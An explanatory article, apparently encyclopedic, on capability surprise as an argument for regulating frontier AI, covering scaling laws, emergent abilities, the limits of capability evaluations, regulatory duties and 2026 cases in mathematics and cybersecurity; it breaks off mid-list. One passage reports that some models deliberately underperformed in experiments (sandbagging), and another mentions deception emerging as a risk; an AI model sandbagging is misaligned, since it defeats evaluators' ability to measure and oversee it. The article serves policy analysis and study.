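# Capability surprise as a reason to regulate frontier AI models

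## How AI models are built, and what regulating them in advance means

Capability surprise occurs when an AI model turns out to have an ability that the people responsible for it or overseeing it did not expect. Since 2022, researchers and governments have cited such surprises as a reason to regulate frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are at or near the limit of current ability and might have dangerous abilities. A general-purpose model can translate, answer questions, write computer code and more, so nobody can list all its uses beforehand, and these might include helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Advocates of early regulation conclude that governments should place duties on developers before anyone knows what a new model can do. Critics reply, among other things, that some of the sudden gains cited as evidence came from the way researchers scored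 their tests.

The dispute rests on how developers train and test models, and on an older distinction between rules that apply before harm and rules that apply after.

### Pre-training and the scaling law

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. During pre-training, the first main stage of training, developers feed the model text gathered from across the internet. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and a program checks which word actually followed and shifts the parameters slightly so that this word would have received a higher probability. After billions or trillions of such corrections, the model has learned grammar, facts and many skills that nobody programmed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment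 that grew out of the 2023 government summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, describes pre-training runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Developers track progress with a single number, the loss, which is the model's average prediction error. In one way of calculating it, the penalty is 1 if the model gave the right word a probability of one half, and it rises by 1 each time that probability halves, so a quarter gives 2 and an eighth gives 3. The loss is the average of these penalties over a large body of text, and a lower loss means better prediction.

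A scaling law is a regular relation between the resources spent on training and this average error. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted the loss of language models as a power law of the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation, or compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

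L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here C is compute (or data, or model size), L∞ is a floor that the loss does not go below, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable, so no model, however large, could guess every next word. Each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, the loss above the floor shrinks by the same proportion.

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, as an example with invented but plausible numbers shows. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00, the floor is 1.00 and α is 0.05. Ten times the compute shrinks the gap to the floor by about 11 per cent and brings the loss to 2.78. A hundred times the compute brings it to 2.59, and a thousand times to 2.42. Halving the gap would take roughly a million times the original compute. In practice the exponent is small for many language models, so very large increases in compute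 produce modest reductions in loss.

The curve is still valuable to a developer because it is regular. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare parameters, data and training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction: the loss improves predictably if all of them grow together, but too little of one holds back the rest. A company can therefore estimate the cost of reaching a given loss before it spends the money. However, "law" is too strong a word for these relations. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out that they lack the centuries of precise experiment behind physical laws, and that the fitted exponents need not be universal.

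### What the average leaves out

People want to know whether a model can add two numbers, draft a contract or find a flaw in a program, but its loss is not enough to determine any of these.

A model can gain a whole skill while its average loss barely changes. Suppose that one word in 10,000 of the test text is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model goes from hopeless on those words (a penalty of 10 each) to perfect (a penalty of 0). The average loss falls by only 0.001. In the illustration above, a tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.22, so the gain in addition would be too small to notice within the general improvement. The curve could look just as smooth if the model had not improved at addition at all and the improvement were spread over other kinds of text. Ganguli and colleagues call any specific task a "tiny slice" of what the model predicts, one that can change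 quickly while the whole changes smoothly, and they compare the difference to that between daily weather and seasonal averages.

The loss is still informative, because models tend to improve on many tasks at once as it falls, and on some tasks the score follows the loss closely enough for a forecast. But the link is loose and holds on average. The scaling law does not predict when a particular ability will appear, especially one that nobody has thought to measure. In 2022, researchers reported several abilities that seemed to appear abruptly.

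### What happens after pre-training

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text and does not yet work well as an assistant. Developers change that in post-training, which covers all training after the main run. They may train the model on examples from one field, such as radiological images, or have people judge its answers and reward the ones they prefer. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, they can reward correctness directly. Post-training mostly happens before release, but developers often repeat it afterwards to update the model. Outsiders can also do their own if they have access to the parameters or if the developer offers further training as a service. Post-training needs far less compute than pre-training, but Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains in ability have come increasingly from this stage and from using more compute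 when the model runs.

Scaffolding is the software around a model, such as a web browser, a memory, tools for running programs, and instructions to try again after a failure. It changes what the model can accomplish without changing its parameters. With scaffolding, a model can run a computer command instead of only suggesting it, read the error message, and correct itself. Developers add scaffolding when they turn a model into a product, as OpenAI did when it built ChatGPT around its GPT models, and customers and researchers keep building more for as long as the model is available.

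Reasoning models work through long intermediate steps before they answer. They learn to do this in post-training and do it after release whenever someone asks them a question. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning system checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean. The extra steps use compute each time the model answers, so the same model may solve a problem when it has a lot of compute for reasoning and fail when it has little. Some chains of reasoning are also repetitive or lead nowhere.

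A model's abilities can therefore change after release. Pre-training is over, but developers may resume post-training, new scaffolding will appear, and users will decide how much computing power to use for each answer.

### What a test can show

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and in this field it mostly tests for dangerous abilities. Testers might give the model exam questions in virology or ask it to break into a practice computer system. If the model succeeds, they know it can do at least that task under those conditions. They learn much less if it fails, because it might have succeeded with a better prompt, further training or better scaffolding.

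Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. For example, on a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of buffer overflows, a common software flaw in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. A separate team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model new scaffolding, and it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. One test of one kind of flaw cannot establish how large such gaps usually are, but there is other evidence that they can be large. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, found that on certain tasks in which a model acts as an agent, the method used to draw out its abilities made much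 more difference than the model's version.

A developer's test result depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, software and amount of training used to draw out the model's capabilities. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) notes that a third party with better software or more compute can exceed that result. Some models have also deliberately underperformed in experiments, which is called sandbagging.

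A test that fails to draw out a dangerous ability can still be useful, though. Barnett and Thiergart accept that when the danger is misuse by people, testers need only be better than the likely attackers at drawing out an ability. Testers might manage this by using something attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. They lose this advantage if the developer publishes the model's parameters or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart also judged in 2024 that evaluations at the time very probably missed important routes to harm. Successful tests need careful interpretation too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which models do well in controlled settings but worse in real work, so a high score on a virology exam does not prove that a model could guide someone through a laboratory procedure.

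Companies have already had to act on this kind of uncertainty. In 2025 several released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although the companies had not shown that the models had this ability.

### Rules before the harm and rules after it

A city can deal with food poisoning in two ways, and most cities use both. It can inspect a restaurant's kitchen before it opens, or it can let customers who fall ill sue the owner. The inspection is ex ante regulation, from the Latin for "beforehand", and the lawsuit is an ex post remedy, which applies after harm has happened.

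Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between regulating in advance and relying on lawsuits after harm: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay in full for the harm, how likely the party is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. A software company might be unable to pay for the harm from an epidemic, whereas a restaurant owner can usually compensate a few sick customers. Claims over AI harms are also hard to prove in court because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, the harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and responsibility is spread over developers, the firms that build on their models, and users.

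Of the factors on Shavell's list, knowledge is the awkward one to apply to AI. Developers know far more about their models than any government does, which would ordinarily favour leaving precautions to them under the threat of liability. That reason weakens if a model's abilities surprise the developer too, but the government still knows no more than it did before. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* finds that regulators lack perfect information, and that liability is less effective when injurers may escape suit or cannot pay. It concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) similarly shows that, under uncertainty, advance rules can correct inefficiencies that arise when a society relies only on liability for negligence. Both papers use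 general models of accidents, which support having some advance rules for hazardous activities but leave open how strict rules for AI should be.

Kitchen inspectors know what to look for, but ex ante duties on frontier models apply before anyone knows which abilities the model has, as well as before harm has occurred.

### Four degrees of advance duty

Advance duties differ greatly in how much they demand. The table sets out four, from the weakest to the strictest.

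| Duty | What the developer must do | What the authority can do | Equivalent for a restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or hand over information, such as a safety plan or test results | Read it and ask about it | Listing allergens on the menu |
| Notification | Tell the authority that it is training a model or is about to release one | Watch and prepare | Registering with the city before opening |
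| Mandatory testing | Run specified evaluations, or let outsiders run them, and report the results | Choose the tests and examine the results | Undergoing a kitchen inspection |
| Licence or approval | Wait for permission before training or release | Refuse, delay or attach conditions | Obtaining a permit without which it may not open |

Laws can combine these duties and apply them at different stages of a model's development and use. Disclosure is the lightest duty. Bengio and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, as laws that in some cases require developers to share information about risks. Disclosure can reveal only what the developer already knows, but its form matters. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* proposes that developers publish each test result as a lower bound on the model's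 capabilities, along with the test conditions, so that others can see what nobody tried.

Notification gives the authority more time. If it is required before training, the model's abilities do not exist yet, so lawmakers must define which models the law covers by something else, such as the amount of compute the developer plans to use. Mandatory testing is the first of the four measures that can itself uncover an ability unknown to the developer, although failing to find an ability does not show that the model lacks it.

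Under a licence, a developer may not go ahead until the authority agrees, whereas a developer that has complied with the other three duties may go ahead unless some further rule stops it. Because tests rarely show that an ability is absent, the authority would have to decide how much doubt to accept. If it demanded proof of safety, it could keep every new model off the market. Even a careful review at release would reveal little about what the model could do with scaffolding that someone builds a year later.

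The question is whether the surprises that AI models have produced give governments good reason to impose duties on developers before anyone knows what the next model can do, and if so, which of the four duties. A sound answer must allow that some of the best-known surprises may have come from how the models were measured.

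## Predictable progress and unpredictable abilities in the 2022 research

Two papers from 2022 presented early evidence that AI models gain abilities nobody foresaw. Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the first in February for policymakers as well as engineers. Researchers from Google, Stanford and two other institutions published the second in June and defined the term "emergent ability" in it.

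### Four claims about large models

The Anthropic team claimed that general performance improves smoothly as a model grows, but that performance on a specific task can change abruptly. They also claimed that because people can type anything into a model, an ability may stay unknown until someone happens to make a request that brings it out. Finally, they claimed that outputs are open-ended too, and that nobody can predict how a given model will answer a given question.

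The first claim rests on scaling laws, and the team ran an experiment to show how a developer might use one. They gave models of increasing size a person's age, gender, occupation and past film ratings, and had each model predict how that person would rate another film from 1 to 5. The typical error fell smoothly from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest, compared with 1.91 for random guessing and 0.82 for specialised software. By extending the curve, the team estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that software, several thousand times as many as the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A company could have used this estimate to conclude that the project was not worth the money, without building anything.

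### Three abrupt gains

The team supported the second claim with three examples from earlier papers. The first was three-digit addition. Accuracy was below 1 per cent for versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent for the version with 13 billion, and 80 per cent for the version with 175 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, had already noted the large jump between the two biggest versions.

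The second example was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Small versions of Gopher, a model from the AI company DeepMind, scored under 30 per cent, while the full version, with 280 billion parameters, reached 60 per cent. DeepMind reported in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) that this exceeded the forecasts people had recorded beforehand. Scores in abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, however, showed no upward trend with model size.

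GPT-3 has no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and Gopher has none between about 7 and 280 billion. In both cases the ability appeared somewhere in the gap, so the data cannot show whether it came all at once or improved steadily.

The third example was writing computer programs. When Google researchers doubled the size of a model from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of its programs that solved the given problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) also reported the share of problems that a model solved in at least one of its attempts, which rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. How regular the same models' progress looked therefore depended on which share the researchers measured.

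Ganguli and colleagues described all three abilities as fairly harmless and warned that harmful ones might appear the same way. They inferred this without an example of a dangerous ability appearing abruptly, and the harmful behaviour they measured grew gradually.

### An ability nobody had looked for

The team's third claim is that a model can have abilities that go unnoticed because nobody has asked for them. The video game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 trained further for fantasy role-play. Players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any subject, which gave them unintended access to GPT-3's general abilities.

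The team's main evidence was an experiment on predicting recidivism, meaning whether a person who has been arrested will offend again. American courts have used a commercial risk score called COMPAS for this, and the news organisation ProPublica had published data on more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, including their scores and whether they reoffended. Ganguli and colleagues turned each defendant's record into a short description giving sex, age, current charge and prior convictions, and ended it by asking whether the person would commit another crime within two years. They showed the model 50 cases with answers, then gave it a new case and compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". They tested models of several sizes, with and without the defendant's race in the description.

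The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, did almost as well as the commercial product. The table also gives the ratio of false positive rates for Black and white defendants. A false positive is a person who was predicted to reoffend but did not, and a ratio of 1 would mean these errors were equally common in both groups.

| System | Accuracy | False-positive rate for Black defendants, relative to white defendants |
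|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 66% | 1.92 |
| 52-billion-parameter model, race left out | 63% | 1.50 |
| 52-billion-parameter model, race included | 63% | 2.21 |

The predictive result is modest. The authors called both the models and COMPAS unreliable, and they argued that nobody should use language models for this task. They also warned that such datasets contain measurement errors. A second measure of fairness showed no clear trend with model size. The model with race included had the most unequal ratio, but it made fewer false positives than COMPAS in both groups.

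The experiment shows a different kind of surprise from the sudden improvement at addition. Accuracy rose with model size, and the gap between Black and white defendants widened smoothly from about 12 billion parameters, although the paper introduced the experiment with talk of "abrupt emergence". Anyone who had plotted the curve could have predicted the ability. But the models had not been built to judge defendants, and it took a researcher with a suitable prompt to discover that they could do so about as well as a product already on the market, and with a similar bias.

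The evidence for the fourth claim, about outputs, includes both patterns. When the team asked an AI assistant to say something offensive, it instead listed offences by other AI systems, got some of the facts wrong, and gave misleading answers when questioned. Nobody could have predicted that particular reply. But the average toxicity of the models' text, as scored by an automated detector, rose steadily with model size.

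### Why companies build what they cannot foresee

Together, the four claims explain why developers might release models whose abilities they do not know. Scaling laws, the authors wrote, "de-risk" investment in larger models, because a company knows roughly what it will get for its money. A search company, for example, does not need to know which queries a new model will improve, because its income depends on average performance. But a single ability can cause harm, and developers cannot tell from average performance whether a model has such an ability.

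"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also lists scientific curiosity and prestige as motives for developing large models, and cites how quickly others followed GPT-3. By January 2022, organisations in the United States, Britain, China, South Korea and Israel had announced at least nine other models with 100 billion or more parameters. This fits the paper's account, though rivalry alone could have produced the same rush. Anthropic, itself a developer, had trained the models in the recidivism test.

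### What the authors asked for

Ganguli and colleagues made five recommendations, which Anthropic repeated in a short memo for policymakers that September. These included a call for governments to give academics access to large amounts of computing power, so that people outside the companies could study these models. Training one then cost between one and ten million dollars, far less than a large physics project. The recommendations also called for developers to publish their red teaming methods and get better at the practice, in which people attack a model to find harmful behaviour before release. Funders were urged to pay for better evaluation tools, especially ones that search for new abilities instead of only measuring known ones.

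The fourth recommendation was to study abrupt jumps. The authors' impression, which they called anecdotal, was that jumps occur in only a minority of tasks but are "not especially rare". They did not know how often jumps happen, which tasks they affect, or whether any warning signs precede them.

The fifth recommendation was to try new forms of governance, such as oversight bodies that could publicly censure a company, and company board members elected to represent civil society or academia. Industry, academics and governments would develop voluntary best practices, which governments could later turn into standards and legislation. Governments should also support auditing and monitor the abilities of models already in use. These measures did not include licensing, which entered the argument with the regulatory proposals of 2023.

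### The definition of an emergent ability

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described abrupt gains as a general category in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The idea goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", on how a change in quantity can bring a change in kind.

In practice they applied a stricter test. Scores on a task had to stay close to random guessing until models reached a certain size, then rise well above that level. The short definition does not require a sudden rise, but the word "emergent" has since come to imply one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes emergent abilities as appearing abruptly instead of improving gradually. The recidivism result was surprising, but it does not count as an emergent ability by this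 standard.

Wei and colleagues concluded from their definition that nobody can predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. This conclusion applies only to predictions that extend the trend in past scores, and it leaves open whether some other measurement would have given warning.

### The evidence for emergence

The authors gathered other researchers' published results on several families of models. Most came from few-shot prompting, in which a person shows the model a few solved examples and then a new case, with no further training. The table gives some of the abilities they listed and the smallest model in which each appeared. The last column gives training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

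| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Maths word problems, with written steps | LaMDA (Google) | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
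| Identifying the intended meaning of a word (Word in Context) | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These thresholds mark where models first do clearly better than chance, and a model at the threshold may still be poor at the task. The threshold for three-digit arithmetic is 13 billion parameters, but GPT-3 at that size added three-digit numbers correctly only 8 per cent of the time.

Word in Context is the most instructive case because experts had explained why models failed at it before a larger model's success overturned their explanation. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. They suggested building a model of similar size with a different design. Google then trained PaLM without that change, and the 540-billion-parameter version did better than chance, although the 62-billion-parameter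 version had not.

Performance on the maths word problems depended on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The technique was no better than ordinary prompting on small models and began to help at around 100 billion parameters. A developer who had tried it only on small models would have concluded that it did not work.

To see how common the pattern was, Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers. They classed 67 tasks as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these patterns. About a third were therefore emergent, which agrees with the Anthropic team's impression that such tasks are a minority but not rare. Two members of the team sorted the tasks by hand, and the result could depend on how a contributor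 had written the test. For example, several versions of simple arithmetic count as smooth, while "modified arithmetic" counts as emergent.

### Doubts the authors raised themselves

Wei and colleagues considered whether the scoring had created the jumps. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model can get steadily closer to the right answer without its score rising. They checked six emergent tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores were no better than chance. But on three tasks the jumps remained under scoring that gives partial credit, and jumps also appeared in multiple-choice tests, where an answer cannot be partly right. They concluded that scoring was at best an incomplete explanation. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues challenged the original claim, arguing that the choice of metric might account for the suddenness.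 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents both the claim and the challenge.

They also did not treat the size at which an ability appears as fixed. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice as large, did not. The researchers suggested better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. Since then, much smaller models have learned to add. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a version of Meta's LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters, smaller than the GPT-3 model that managed 8 per cent, scored 100 per cent on simple addition without any special training in arithmetic.

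Wei and colleagues thought that the tasks no model could yet do were the most likely to emerge next, and that risks might emerge in the same way. They mentioned accidental deception and producing harmful content as possible examples. They proposed no rules of their own, but listed data filtering, forecasting and governance as responses that other researchers had suggested.

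## Five ways an ability can be unexpected

People call an ability unexpected for different reasons. Researchers might have foreseen GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition with a better forecast, but only a wider search would have revealed the 2022 models' ability to predict reoffending. A law meant to deal with surprises has to suit the kind of surprise it addresses.

The table defines five kinds of capability surprise according to who failed to expect the ability, and why.

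| Kind | What happens | What would have prevented the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Unforeseen | Before training, results from smaller models give no sign that the larger model will have the ability | Better forecasting |
| (b) Undetected | The model has the ability at release, but nobody looks for it, or looks hard enough | Broader testing before release |
| (c) Added later | A new technique gives the model the ability after release | Re-testing after release |
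| (d) Early | People expect the ability, but it arrives sooner than they forecast | Faster monitoring of progress |
| (e) Undisclosed | The developer knows of the ability, but regulators or the public do not | Disclosure |

Only an unforeseen ability (a) depends on a sudden jump. If researchers measure an ability in small models and it improves steadily, they can extend the curve to estimate when a larger model will have it. The curve misleads them if it stays flat and then turns sharply upwards, as the addition scores seemed to. An ability that improves smoothly can still surprise people if nobody plotted the curve (b), if the technique that brings out the ability does not exist yet (c), if progress speeds up (d), or if the developer keeps the curve to itself (e).

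The remedies also differ in difficulty. Forecasting a jump requires picking the right task to watch and finding a measure that changes before the score does. Wei and colleagues found such a measure for six tasks, but only after results from larger models had shown which tasks to check. Disclosure is far easier in principle, because the developer already has the information.

### An ability that needs a new technique

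When a model solves maths problems only with chain-of-thought prompting, a useful test is whether a competent tester, using the methods known at release, would have found the ability. The technique changes nothing inside the model, so one could argue that the model had the ability all along and its testers failed to detect it (b), but testers cannot try a technique that nobody has thought of.

By that standard, the reoffending predictions were undetected (b), because the researchers obtained them with few-shot prompting, which OpenAI had already described when it introduced GPT-3. Written reasoning, obtained through chain-of-thought prompting, was added later (c) for any large model released before the technique was known. Testing before release could not have prevented that surprise, but testing again once the technique appeared would have caught it. The classification changes with time.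 Once chain-of-thought prompting is common knowledge, an ability that a developer misses by leaving it out of tests on the next model counts as undetected (b).

### A model that only its developer can use

OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model looks like a clear case of an undisclosed ability (e). According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September 2026, the company began training the model on 28 August. Within days, staff set it to work on some of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. In a passage quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI said that rumours of solutions by others and a "step change" in the model's performance had prompted the attempt. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the work started, the model's agents reached an answer to the roughly 90-year-old question of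 whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. The company published the proof three days later in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

The public learned of that result after only three days, so the surprise that the ability existed was brief. The surprise about its extent has lasted longer. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released hundreds of further manuscripts and said it was still "working to responsibly release" the model. Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, which suggests that most attempts led to nothing it published. Outsiders can check the proofs but cannot give the model their own problems.

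OpenAI also withheld some of what its advisers had asked for, including the prompts and the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The company had said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. About 42 per cent of the main results had a version that a computer could check. Like any successful test, the proofs that hold up set only a lower bound on the model's abilities and are weak evidence of its reliability.

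The pace of the model's progress surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians too, the company wrote. OpenAI already expected its models to do research mathematics, so the ability was not unforeseen (a), though "step change" might suggest it was. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes testing models on open problems during development and mentions that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture in May. Because it was the speed that surprised the mathematicians, the ability was early (d) for them and undisclosed (e) for everyone else.

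The earlier set of ten results came from Astra, then OpenAI's next major model. The blogger thezvi remarked in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that nobody knew how far Astra was ahead of models already on sale. If those models could have produced some of those results, the public already had access to the ability before OpenAI announced it, but nobody had detected it (b).

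In July 2025, OpenAI similarly announced that an experimental model had earned 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported that the result surprised even people inside the company, which had no plans to release the model in the following months. A duty that begins at release would not yet have applied to either model at the time of these results. Proving theorems is harmless in itself, but a developer could also learn of a dangerous ability months before anyone outside does.

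### The disputed case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, partly because of its cybersecurity abilities. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

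According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained the model to have cyber skills and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* went further, reporting that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks at all. The first claim could be true without the second, since a developer can include some security exercises in general coding training without aiming to produce a skilled attacker.

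Neither claim shows whether Anthropic foresaw the skills, because a developer can expect an ability that it did not train for. Finding flaws in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing and fixing programs, so a company improving its model's coding had reason to expect better hacking as well. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges readers to treat companies' release documents as advertising, and skills that appear without being trained for make a model sound impressive. That is a reason to be cautious about where the skills came from, since only Anthropic can describe this, but there is independent evidence of how strong they are.

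The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, gives models cybersecurity tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then works out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had substantially exceeded the trend fitted to earlier models. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks estimated to take an expert eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also exceeded the trend, which makes it less likely that the result was a quirk of one company's model.

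It is hard to determine how far ahead Mythos Preview was. A model's limit can't be measured if it never fails the longest tasks, and AISI had only a few human timings for those six. AISI also capped the text a model could process at 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) and gave it only simple scaffolding. Both choices made the scores comparable over time, but AISI says they understate what the models can do. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the earlier trend or part of a new, faster one.

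Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, argued in May 2026 that the alarm was misplaced. ClawdBytes' *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) summarises his case. He pointed out that Mythos Preview was in line with earlier models on the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles by combining many benchmark results into a single score. He also objected that METR's best-known measure requires a model to succeed only half the time. Finally, he attributed much of the model's gain to symbolic tools (conventional software that follows explicit rules) and not to scale alone.

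The objection about the pass mark does not apply to AISI's result, which used 80 per cent. His point about tools is stronger. If he is right, some of the gain came from a source that the scaling law does not describe, and similar tools might improve older models as well.

The two trend claims are compatible. A general index averages over many skills, so a model can be far ahead in one field and unremarkable overall, just as a model can learn to add while its average loss hardly changes. Software engineering seems to fall in between. AISI calculated from METR's results that the length of software tasks that models could complete with 80 per cent success had been doubling every 4.2 months, and adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only to 4 months. The cyber scores are more relevant to assessing the danger of cyberattacks, although AISI's tasks cover only some of the skills a real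 attack would need.

Mythos Preview's cyber skills fit the definition of an unforeseen ability (a) poorly, because earlier models already performed above chance. AISI has tracked cyber skills since 2023 and described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The ability was not undetected (b) either, since Anthropic found it before any general release. The model scored 100 per cent on Cybench, a standard set of cybersecurity challenges, so this test could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model.

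Early (d) fits best. People had expected AI models to become capable of serious cyberattacks, but this one was further along than the trend implied. There was also a smaller surprise of the added kind (c). AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later, and found it clearly stronger. It was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on small company networks, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts at one and 3 of 10 at the other, which no model had solved before. The networks had no active defences, and the model started with access to them. Even so, the gain came without a new model release, and AISI found it only by re-testing.

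The skills were undisclosed (e) to most people until Anthropic announced them. However, AISI had tested the model before deployment, so the skills were not necessarily new to every government.

### Forecasts and results in 2026

AISI's estimates of the pace of progress became outdated within months. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Starting from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, models would reach one-hour tasks in about 15 months at the slower rate and about 9 months at the faster one. A government that had planned around the November estimate would have had about six months less to prepare than it thought. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both estimates.

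AISI does not present its curve as a prediction, so a model that beats it has not strictly proved a forecast wrong. But the results surprised people in government. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in a statement carried by longform.social that cyber capabilities were advancing "much faster than we expected".

Specialists outside government also expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting, concluded in 2026 from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is evidence of early abilities (d), which do not require a sudden jump. Some experts gave higher estimates that may have been close to the truth, so how surprised a regulator is will depend partly on whose forecasts it uses.

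The gap between expectation and result was even wider in mathematics, though the evidence is more anecdotal. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math* reports that five years ago OpenAI's researchers celebrated when a model scored 55 per cent on a test of simple word problems. Children aged nine to twelve scored 60 per cent. At the time, people thought mathematics would be among the last fields AI would transform. Progress in mathematics may not predict progress in fields where answers are harder to check.

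Forecasts can also overestimate progress. According to ClawdBytes, Marcus warns that exponential curves always flatten eventually, and a government that assumed a constant doubling time could impose duties for abilities that arrive years late or never. Frequent measurement would reveal a slowdown as well as an acceleration, but only if the tests are hard enough to measure further progress, and several no longer are. Without its token limit, AISI found success rates so high that it could not calculate a time horizon, and OpenAI turned to unsolved problems after its models saturated its existing maths benchmarks. AISI is now building harder tests, including simulated networks with active defenders.

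## The argument for regulating before abilities are known

If forecasts of AI progress can go out of date within months, a government that waits to learn what the next model can do may act too late. In 2023 researchers and company executives used this worry to argue for new rules. *Frontier AI regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the fullest version of the argument. It was a white paper by 24 people at universities, research institutes, a law firm and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

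The authors did not number their steps, but their case rests on five premises:

1. New frontier models can have dangerous abilities that nobody foresaw.
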